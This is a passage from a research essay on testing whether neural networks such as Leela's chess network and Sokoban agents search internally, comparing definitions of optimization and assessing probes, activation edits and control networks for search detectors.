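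Mészáros and colleagues ran a stronger experiment by removing positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. Their network solved the full line in 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, chance alone could produce that difference. But a rule learned from ordinary positions may still apply when there is a third queen. For example, a rook can still give mate along the back row. The result suggests that the network's rules do not depend much on piece counts, which fits both stored patterns and look-ahead.

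Researchers could instead remove a tactic from the training data. ChessBench is public, so they could search it for every position in which a knight sacrifice opens a column for a rook to give mate, delete these positions and their mirror images, and train a new network on the rest. They should keep the positions that arise after the sacrifice, where the rook mates at once. The network would then learn each part of the tactic without training on the parts combined.

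If the new network solved these puzzles about as often as one trained on all the data, a stored copy of the tactic could not be the reason. The network would have to be combining more general knowledge, as look-ahead does. If it failed on them but still solved other tactics of similar difficulty, that would favour stored patterns. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with wider deletions, from one column to all rook mates that follow a sacrifice. How much they had to delete before the network began to fail would show how general its rules are, which is what Jenner and the critic were arguing about.

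The critic proposed a variant for networks with two outputs. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but would leave one tactic out of the mate-prediction examples only. The network would learn to play the tactic but would get no examples labeling it as a forced mate. A network that looks ahead can follow its own moves to the final position and recognize the mate there, while one that relies on stored patterns should miss it. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, because two outputs that share most of their computation may also share their patterns. Missing the mate would therefore be more informative than finding it, especially for a narrowly defined tactic.

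Another option is to test the network with slightly altered rules, as Cruz suggests, or with a different goal. In a help-mate, for example, both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. A procedure that follows lines of play would need only a new way of choosing the opponent's moves, while tactics built around forced replies would lose most of their value. The critic therefore expected a network that looks ahead to learn help-mates much faster than one that relies on patterns.

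Learning help-mates quickly would not be enough to show that Leela searches, because Jenner expected it to learn them faster than an untrained network would, mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition than to search. A better comparison would use two copies of T82. Before retraining, researchers would disable L12H12 and the other heads that carry information back from later moves. In the second copy, they would disable the same number of unrelated heads. If the copy without the look-ahead heads learned much more slowly, those heads would be doing something general enough to remain useful when the goal changes. If both copies learned equally fast, the look-ahead heads probably serve tactics that work only in ordinary chess.

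## Where does search end and a stored heuristic begin?

Jenner and the critic disagreed partly because neither had a test for when a rule becomes general enough to count as calculation. Negative controls for search detectors have the same problem. They must not search, but people who agree on everything that happens inside a network may still disagree about whether it searches.

The proposed definitions are easiest to compare on a few simple cases:

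- A lookup table returns a stored move for each position, like the one for Nim.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
- A one-move chooser scores about 30 legal moves with a network and plays the highest, as Ruoss and colleagues' program does.
- An unrolled search is a network whose layers carry out a search of fixed depth. In chess, early layers might generate 30 moves and 30 replies to each, middle layers might score the 900 resulting positions, and later layers might pass the scores back to the first moves.
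- A full tree search, like Stockfish's, keeps extending lines of play until time runs out.

### Explicit search over an explicit objective

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the lookup table is not an optimizer, because it neither searches nor represents an objective. The full tree search does both, so it is an optimizer. The unrolled search is one too, because the definition depends on which algorithm a system runs, not how long it runs.

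The thermostat is not an optimizer under this definition. It stores a target temperature, which looks like an explicit objective, but it applies a rule instead of predicting the results of "on" and "off" and comparing them.

The one-move chooser is harder to classify. It lists candidate moves, scores each by its predicted chance of winning, and picks the highest. But if that is enough to meet the definition, the definition is too broad. A policy network also scores every move before the program takes the highest, and an image classifier does the same with labels, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers.

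One could repair the definition by requiring the system to work out what each candidate leads to and evaluate the result. This would exclude an image classifier. A program with a state-value network would meet the requirement, but a program with an action-value network would meet it only if the network itself works out the new position. The repaired definition could therefore classify the two programs differently.

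### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responded to Hubinger and colleagues by dividing optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any available option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. An algorithm that tries many settings of a network's weights is an example. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

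The thermostat is a controller, and the lookup table is a very simple controller when it plays a game. The one-move chooser contains the most basic form of selection, which Demski calls a filter. A filter is weak because it has only one round of selection.

A chess engine with full tree search is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller because it cannot take moves back during a game, but it chooses each move by selecting among lines in its tree. The unrolled search has the same structure. Every chess network is a controller in this sense, so a detector needs to determine whether the network also contains a selection process.

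Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact and found a problem with each. One was that selection gets perfect feedback on every option, but tree search usually has only rough estimates of how good a position is. Another was that only the end result matters in selection, but natural selection seems to be a selection process even though every generation has to survive. Demski also considered that the terms might describe two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. In that case, the same chess engine could be a controller in one analysis and a selector in another.

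### Direct and amortized optimization

The distinction between direct and amortized optimization depends on when the optimization takes place. The Conjecture essay, by Beren Millidge, states it in the notation of Bayesian statistics. Direct optimization computes

θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

Here x is the case at hand, and the answer θ is the set of parameters of an approximate probability distribution q. The KL divergence gets smaller as q fits the model p better, and "argmin" means the θ that makes it smallest. A computer has to solve this problem again for every new x.

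Amortized optimization computes

φ* = argmin_φ E[L(θ*, f_φ(x))].

Here f_φ is a function with adjustable weights φ, such as a neural network. L measures how far its output is from a known good answer θ*, and E is the average over a dataset of solved cases. The essay puts a θ on the left of this formula too, but the minimum is over φ. The computer does this minimization only once, during training.

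Tree search is a direct optimizer that looks for the best move in one chess position. Training produces an amortized optimizer by looking for network weights that reproduce good moves across millions of positions. With unlimited computing power, tree search would find the best move, but the network would still only become the best possible predictor of its training answers. A network trained on Stockfish's 50-millisecond scores would learn Stockfish's mistakes too.

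The lookup table is amortized, and full tree search is direct. The one-move chooser is a hybrid because it compares amortized scores and takes the highest. The thermostat fits neither formula well because it applies a fixed rule, like an amortized system, but nobody trained it on solved cases.

The unrolled search shows why "amortized" is a risky label for a control. Training such a network follows the second formula, but the trained network does something like the first. The essay describes a learned optimizer in this way, as a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortized function. So we can't tell what a network computes just from knowing that it learned from an engine's answers.

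Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, has a term for the case in between. A fully amortized model goes straight from the problem to the answer and never uses the objective after training. A semi-amortized model does use it, usually over several steps. For example, a model might start from a learned guess y and repeat

y ← y − α ∇C(y; x)

a fixed number of times, where C is the cost to minimize, ∇C is its gradient and α is the step size. The unrolled search is semi-amortized if its layers score the positions they generate. But the gradient example improves a single answer without ever comparing it with a rival, so a system can optimize directly without meeting the definition of search used here.

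| Case | Explicit search and objective? | Selection or control? | Direct or amortized? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | No | Control | Amortized |
| Thermostat | No, unless "on" and "off" count as candidates | Control | Unclear |
| Best of 30 scored moves | Yes, but only one move deep | One round of selection inside a controller | Both |
| Fixed-depth search in layers | Yes | Selection inside a controller | Amortized in training, direct in use |
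| Full tree search | Yes | Selection inside a controller | Direct, often with amortized scores |

### Why there may be no sharp line

The definitions work best on the lookup table and full tree search, but no strong chess network used alone closely resembles either. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a 2024 essay, argues that networks make the distinction even less clear. A forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search, and must do so with a series of heuristics. Networks that search and networks that don't would then both consist of heuristics.

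T82 has 49,152 activations after each layer, too few to store 900 positions square by square, which would take 57,600 entries. A third move would raise the total to about 27,000 positions and 1.7 million entries. A network could save space by storing only the differences between positions or following only a few lines, but it would then need heuristics to decide what to leave out.

A network with limited depth may still be able to search. Stockfish searches, even though it also stops at a limited depth and uses heuristics to skip most lines. The network's depth limit also applies only to a single pass. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out certain tree-search procedures exactly if it writes down each step, so that each pass makes one choice and leaves a record for the next.

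NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, give another reason to doubt that transformers search within a forward pass. Each layer has its own weights, so a network that evaluates positions at several stages has to learn the evaluation separately for each one. This makes long chains of repeated steps hard to learn. The problem matters less for a shallow search that evaluates many candidates at once, because a layer uses the same weights on every square.

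Even if a network searches, its candidates may not look like moves. Chess masters remember positions from real games as groups of pieces, an advantage they lose when the pieces are placed at random. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a network might likewise search over compressed concepts. It might also consider threats instead of moves, since any good plan has to deal with a serious threat. A probe trained to find the squares of future moves could miss a comparison between two threats.

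One response is to widen the definition of search to cover every search algorithm, as *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to do. The essay lists ten operations that a search might use, including generating, eliminating, comparing and merging options. Its broadest definition covers any process that starts with sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing one action. The essay calls this definition useless because it is too broad to guide a test.

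The broad definition of search excludes so little that even the Nim lookup table can meet it. Suppose the program keeps the table's 119 entries in order and finds the right one by binary search, halving the list at each step. After at most seven halvings, one entry is left, and the program plays its move. This counts as search under the broad definition because the program started with a set of options, narrowed it repeatedly and ended with a single action.

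The essay suggests looking for individual operations instead, such as evaluating or modifying options, and predicts that finding one would be strong evidence of search. That seems too optimistic for chess, because every value network evaluates positions, whether or not anything compares the results.

### Measuring differences of degree

In his exchange with the critic, Jenner described a spectrum with a lookup table at one end and brute-force tree search without heuristics at the other. He placed Leela's network far from both ends but found it hard to be more precise. The critic expected a turning point where a network starts to replace stored knowledge with a general algorithm, as happens in some toy tasks. Jenner saw no such point, because a system stores less as soon as it moves away from the lookup table.

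The exclusive-or rule for Nim does not fit anywhere on this spectrum. It stores almost nothing, like brute-force search, but compares no moves, like the table. How much a system stores can therefore vary separately from how much it compares candidates, so a network can memorize less without searching more.

The lack of a sharp boundary does not prevent measurement. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) measures how much language models use the lines they write out while reasoning about a game. The researchers extracted a search tree from each piece of written reasoning and compared several models of how the tree might lead to the chosen move:

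- The full-tree model passes scores up from the deepest positions by minimax.
- The myopic model scores only the position right after each candidate move.
- The no-tree model ignores the written tree and scores every legal move.

The study also used a model with an adjustable number γ, which is equivalent to the myopic model when γ is 0 and the full-tree model when γ is 1. A capture that looks good at first but leads to the loss of a queen two moves later scores high when γ is 0 and low when γ is 1. Fitting γ to real choices therefore estimates how much the deeper positions affect them. The study concluded that language models do not act on their deeper search, even though they write it out.

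A single forward pass leaves no written search tree, so researchers would first have to recover the candidates and their evaluations from activations. They could then test, as they would with a written tree, how much the choice depends on positions beyond the next one.

### Four working criteria

Of the four criteria below, only the comparison of candidates is part of the definition of search used here. Search tends to produce the other three, but other mechanisms can produce them too.

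#### Several candidates, compared by their consequences

A network at the search end would represent at least two candidate moves and the outcome it predicts for each, and changing one of those predictions would change its choice. A network at the heuristic end would choose a move directly from features of the current position, without evaluating where the alternatives lead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar criterion for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Using probes, they saw their Sokoban agent form a short route for a box, abandon it because it was infeasible, and form a longer one.

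In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced such a process in the weights of the Sokoban network from their earlier study. Certain groups of activations, which they call path channels, mark the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another path take over.

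In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the activations until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes remained active. They also tested how much the network depends on its path channels by erasing what those channels stored from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

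Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer. The evidence that it compares candidates is strong, but its objective is less explicit. The network favours shorter routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it gives them higher scores. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network is therefore a better positive control for search than for an explicitly represented objective.

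T82 is harder to place, because Cruz's results leave open whether it compares the outcomes of rival lines.

#### Gains from more computation

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network used in these Sokoban studies. The network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when given up to ten extra steps before its first move. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so recurrence alone is not enough to produce this gain.

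A network near the search end should use extra steps to extend or revise its candidates, and should gain most on problems that need this, while one near the stored end should settle on its answer at once. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to use extra steps appeared during training at about the same time as the internal plans, which is further evidence that the gain is linked to planning.

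Researchers cannot give a fixed-layer network more steps, but they can stop it early. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, T82 was rated 993 when stopped after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 at full depth. A search that went one move deeper every few layers might improve more steadily. But the middle layers may hold useful results in a form that the output head cannot use yet, so the small gain between layers 5 and 11 is only weak evidence against search.

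#### Transfer to a changed objective

A search procedure can often keep working when its objective changes. Minimax, for example, needs only one new score to play the variant of Nim where taking the last object loses. For this reason, NicholasKees and janus expect general-purpose search to keep its objective in a separate part of the system.

Editing a small part of the activations or weights should redirect a network at the search end towards a new goal without retraining, whereas many separate patterns would have to change in a network at the stored end. In Sokoban, one could test whether such an edit could make the network push boxes away from targets. Moving a target would not test this, because it changes the input and leaves the goal the same.

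Failure would not rule out search, because the objective may be spread throughout the network or the search may have no consistent objective, which *Searching for Searching for Search* describes as likely for many search algorithms. Nor would success prove search, since the exclusive-or rule is also easy to adapt.

#### Stored knowledge traded for computation

A short program that works out chess moves when it needs them can replace a long book of openings, using less memory but taking longer to run. A network near the search end should therefore need few stored cases for its level of skill and do a lot of work on each new case, while one near the stored end should need many examples of each pattern and do badly where those examples are missing.

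On a set of hard Sokoban levels, a large network without outer search solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues also trained two sizes of network on only 10,000 levels. The smaller network did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the larger one did only 6.5 points worse. The larger network apparently memorized less, even though it had more room to memorize. It also did about three times as much computation per move, so it may have replaced some stored answers with calculation. But large networks often generalize better even on tasks that don't involve search, and learning a compact rule would also take few examples.

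### What a control has to specify

A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The unrolled search compares candidates but cannot use extra time, while the exclusive-or rule adapts easily to a new objective but doesn't compare candidates. So "no search" is too vague a description of a negative control. The people who build the control should state which property it lacks, on which inputs, and how they know.

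Someone offering a chess network as a negative control for a search detector might claim that, on a given set of positions, no forward pass chooses a move by comparing the predicted consequences of two or more first moves. A network that fits this description could still look ahead along a single line, so it would be a valid control for a search detector but not for a look-ahead detector. It could also have a value head, which would make it useful for testing a detector that treats any evaluation as a sign of search.

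Whether a matched imitator is a negative control can depend on the criterion for planning. Guez and colleagues ask whether a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They prefer to judge by behaviour: how well an agent handles new situations, how little data it needs, and whether it benefits from extra time. By this standard, an imitator that did as well as the planner on all three would count as a planner however it worked inside, and flagging it as an optimizer would be correct.

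## What checks have detectors of search faced so far?

No published study appears to have run a search detector on a network that matches a planner but is known not to search. Most of the other checks researchers have used test whether a probe or an intervention works properly, not whether the detector can tell search from skill.

The best example is Sokoban, where researchers have tried every main kind of detector on the type of recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced. The usual version has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps separate activations for each square of the board. This network is also the closest to a positive control among networks that learned by themselves.

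### Scores from behaviour

Some detectors look only at how well an agent pursues its goal. After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' recurrent network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network and 92% for a simpler one. After 20 million steps, the figures had been 80%, 14% and 25%, respectively. When the recurrent network was tested on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version.

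An imitator that made the same moves as a planner would get the same scores. It might even learn faster than a network that learns by trial and error, because each of its training examples contains the result of a completed search.

### Gains from extra thinking steps

The network solves about 5% more levels when it has extra steps before its first move, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a larger gain on levels with longer solutions. On levels that it solved only with six extra steps, the network without those steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, so the extra time seems to have made it less greedy.

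The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most near the start of a level. Making the network wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This suggests it walks in circles to gain time for computation.

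A network that only recognizes stored patterns might use extra time to gather information from distant squares. Taufeeque and colleagues doubt this explanation because their network has a shortcut that shares information across the whole board, and a feed-forward network that processes more of the board in one pass performs worse, though they call this evidence weak. They also found that the benefit of extra time did not depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level. A network that searched in a similar way would probably have needed more time on levels where A* examined more positions.

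The size of the gain from extra steps is not a reliable measure of planning. Bush and colleagues tested a version with one layer that runs nine times per move and another with nine layers that each run once. With five extra steps, the one-layer version solved only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels, while the nine-layer version solved 5.3% more. Yet probes found plans in both networks, and editing those plans changed what both did.

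### Probes for future moves

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict what will happen on each square. One probe predicts the direction in which the next box will leave the square, or that no box will leave it again. Since no box will leave most squares again, a probe could have high accuracy without predicting any pushes. They therefore used macro F1, which averages separate scores for the five possible answers. Each score counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 1.

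In the published results for the network's middle layer, a probe that reads the activations on a single square has a macro F1 of 0.93, while a probe given only the contents of that square of the board scores 0.25. When both probes also read the eight surrounding squares, the scores are 0.95 and 0.52. The network's activations therefore contain much more information about future pushes than a simple probe can extract from the nearby board.

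Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network might store its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They rejected the idea because probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. This shows that their probes can give a negative result for a hypothesis about a plan, but not that they would fail on a network without search. A skilled imitator that doesn't search could recognize a familiar arrangement of boxes and store the whole solution, and a probe could then read future pushes from its activations.

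### Editing the plan

If a network uses a plan, changing the plan should change its actions. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The networks normally choose the short route. To make them choose the long one, the researchers added the probes' direction vectors to the activations. They then repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

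| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: probe vectors | Agent: random vectors | Box takes long route: probe vectors | Box: random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly redirect the agent better than the random vectors, but the random vectors also have some effect. The random vectors' success varied so much that the standard deviation was about as large as the average, or larger. A single random vector would therefore have been a poor comparison, and using five was the right choice.

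Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe can predict well without giving control over the network. Their probe for the next box the agent would move had an F1 score of 74%, but edits based on it produced the intended action only 5.5% of the time. Edits based on the box-direction probe, which had an F1 score of 86%, worked 43.7% of the time. Some of these edits failed because the network would not push a box against a wall where it would get stuck. Counting a success whenever any of the three alternative directions worked raised the success rate to 77.8%.

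These experiments show that the network acts on what it stores, but an imitator might do so too. For example, a program could look up a complete route in a table, copy it into memory and follow it. Editing the copy would change the program's moves, even though the program never compares routes. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged that this part of their work offered very little evidence of search, because their probes had found neither two plans stored at the same time nor anything that could decide between them.

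### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap by tracing how the network builds and compares routes. They assigned a role to 75 of the network's 96 channels, which are sets of activations covering the board. The connections between channels encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition model, a model that predicts the state that follows an action. The activations also work somewhat like a value function, which estimates how good a state or action is, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it.

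Two further results support this account. The researchers found the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. They also predicted that strengthening the connections that extend a route would help the network plan over longer distances. When they made these connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

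Finding a transition model and a value function in a network is not enough to show that it searches. T82 has attention heads that follow the legal moves of chess pieces, and it has a value head, but a skilled imitator might need both to recognize good moves without searching. In Sokoban, the competition between routes is stronger evidence of search. Nobody has yet studied in equal detail a network that plays as well without searching, so it is unclear how many of these structures come with skill alone.

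The Sokoban network is also an imperfect positive control, because researchers used probes, edits and analysis of its weights to establish that it compares routes. A positive result from a similar probe would partly repeat the evidence that qualified the network as a control. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about early work on this project, Garriga-Alonso proposed avoiding this problem with toy models that contain a known reward, so that researchers could check whether a probe finds it. His first toy models made the planning very easy to find but seemed unrealistic. Such models can show how often a detector misses a goal that is present, but measuring false alarms requires models without a goal.

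### Planning or improvising in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may prepare for a later token, for example by choosing a rhyme before it starts the line. Researchers have tried to distinguish this from improvisation, where the model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the distinction into a test of individual features inside a model. A feature counts as planning if it meets two conditions:

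- It promotes a particular later token that is not in the prompt.
- Suppressing it at an earlier point changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

If the feature promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation.

One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before it writes the second line. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B also rhymed, with "habit", but none of its features met both of the test's conditions, and the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

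Of 60 programming tasks that Gemma solved, the method labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave no clear label to the other 36. Some of the unclear cases passed both parts of the test, but the later token was already in the prompt, or suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense. Excluding these cases was sensible, but it also means that the counts of 13 and 11 are weak evidence of how often the model plans.

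One of the positive cases shows how a memorized phrase could be mistaken for planning. Gemma had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which in Python involves the phrase "key=lambda x: x[1]". Before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces this phrase, a feature already promoted the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. They interpret this as planning for the "1", but the phrase is very common in Python, and a model that had memorized it as a unit would probably behave the same way.

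In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a similar pair of conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word and a context that fits it. They argue that decoding a future word is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable output but doesn't need to plan.

Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many errors, but strengthening random features did not help.

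Hanna and Ameisen also checked for a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly promotes "an" because the two often occur together. They strengthened the feature while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features. This is a good check for that shortcut, but the model still represents only one future word, so a positive result is evidence of look-ahead and not of search. On rhyming couplets, even the larger models showed little sign of fitting the line to a planned rhyme.

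*Where's the Plan?* compares probing with patching on rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. Patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. A detector based on the probe alone would have reported a plan at the line break in all three models, though only Gemma was using it.

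None of these studies appears to report an error rate on cases where the right answer is known. The closest substitute is the disagreement between probes and patching, but that concerns only whether a model uses a representation. It does not show how often a model that passes the patching test is only following a stored pattern.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its main example is a probe that uses the activations of the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

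For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" received the label "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

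A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3% accuracy on the real task but 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real task.

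Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a network looks most informative. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the measure for using a control task too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new type of probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By this measure, it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the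 study's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

More recent control tasks test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and success. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position therefore could not explain the difference.

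A search detector might respond to a network's skill rather than to search, and relabelling examples cannot hold skill fixed. A chess version of Hewitt and Liang's test could assign a random "third-move square" to each first move. A selective probe would predict the real third move much better than the random one. But if an imitator's activations contain the third move because it has stored the tactic, the probe will be just as selective on the imitator.

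*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean probing result on one of its tasks, determining whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s. Probes on the trained networks were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. The probes clearly detect something that the networks represent, but their accuracy does not show which procedure produced that representation.

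### What the checks leave open

Untrained networks are a common control, but they are easy to recognize. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they had been trained to do. Claude identified all 10 untrained networks, but it did much worse at telling some trained networks apart. When asked about three language models, one trained on each of English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts. A tool can therefore pass the untrained-network test and still fail to distinguish between trained networks, which a search detector must do.

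A more demanding check uses only problems that a weaker network fails to solve. Jenner and colleagues did this for chess puzzles, and the Sokoban researchers use levels that Guez and colleagues selected in a similar way. For the medium-difficulty set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network whose memory they erased before every move. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels, and they kept only new levels that it failed ten times. Solving those levels requires something that network lacks, but this could be a larger store of patterns rather than search.

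The table compares these checks with what a matched imitator would provide.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out | Is the comparison equally skilled? | Is it known not to search? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained copy | The architecture or the probe produces the result without any training of the network | No | Almost certainly |
| Probe on the raw board | The probe works out the answer from the board | No | Yes |
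| Random squares, heads, features or vectors | Any similar disturbance would have the same effect | Yes, it is the same network | No |
| Problems that a weaker network fails | Patterns available to the weaker network are enough | No | No |
| Control task | The probe has memorized arbitrary labels | Yes, it is the same network | No |
| General text | Later words are easy to decode in any text | Yes, but on a different task | No |

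No row in the table includes an equally skilled network known not to search. Combining several checks does not solve this problem, because a skilled imitator with stored plans could pass all of them.

### A feed-forward network that also tests positive

The closest thing to a published test on an imitator is in an appendix to Bush and colleagues' study. They applied their whole method to a feed-forward network with 24 blocks of layers, trained on Sokoban the same way as the study's recurrent network. The feed-forward network has no memory and cannot use extra thinking steps, so one might have expected it to rely on stored responses.

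The network still tested positive for search. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. In two of four example levels, the decoded plan was complete by the tenth block. In one of these, the network first seemed to send two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. Editing the activations also changed the network's routes.

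Bush and colleagues interpret this as preliminary evidence that the feed-forward network plans too. They may be right, since 24 blocks leave room for a short search. But if the network does not search, the results are a false positive, and the experiment cannot tell us whether it does. It is also hard to explain why the edits worked very well after the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and then refines it. An edit that early might also act like a change to the board, for example by making the short route look blocked, in which case a network could take the long route without having a plan.

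Guez and colleagues came close to building a matched imitator when they trained some of their recurrent networks to copy an expert's moves instead of learning by trial and error. They found that the larger network again generalized better to new levels. Running the extra-steps test and the plan probes on these networks would show whether the signs of planning depend on how a network was trained. It would not give a false-positive rate, because a recurrent network that learns to copy an expert may also learn to search.

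## How would a valid control be built and a detector scored on it?

Researchers would have to look inside an expert-copying network to find out whether it has learned to search, and the tools for that are the detectors that need testing.

Suppose researchers train ten imitators, run a probe for plans on each, and get a positive result on four. If they assume that those four have learned to search and keep only the other six as negative controls, the probe's false-positive rate will be zero however bad the probe is. If they assume that none of the ten searches, they will count four false positives that may be correct detections. In both cases, the false-positive rate depends on an assumption about which imitators search.

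To avoid this, researchers need a reason, independent of the detector, to believe that a control does not search. There are several ways to get one, each with a drawback.

### Evidence that does not come from the detector

The safest control is a network with hand-written weights. For example, a network that stores the lookup table for Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5 needs only one hidden layer. It has 15 inputs, one for each possible size of each pile, and 119 hidden units, one for each position. Each hidden unit computes

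max(0, x + y + z − 2),

where x, y and z are the inputs for the three pile sizes in that unit's position. An input is 1 if the pile has that size and 0 otherwise, so the unit gives 1 in its own position and 0 in all others. A single outgoing weight connects it to the stored move. Anyone can confirm from the weights that nothing in this network represents a later position or compares two moves.

However, only one hidden unit is active at a time, unlike in an ordinary trained network, and a detector might give a negative result for that reason alone. A negative result on this network would therefore be only weak evidence that the detector works, although a positive result would definitely be an error.

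Rules can also be written directly into a network's weights, and this no longer takes much human work. Kundu had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, without any training or feedback. They beat networks trained for 100,000 steps on four of the five, and each implements a textbook controller. However, such tasks rarely require long plans.

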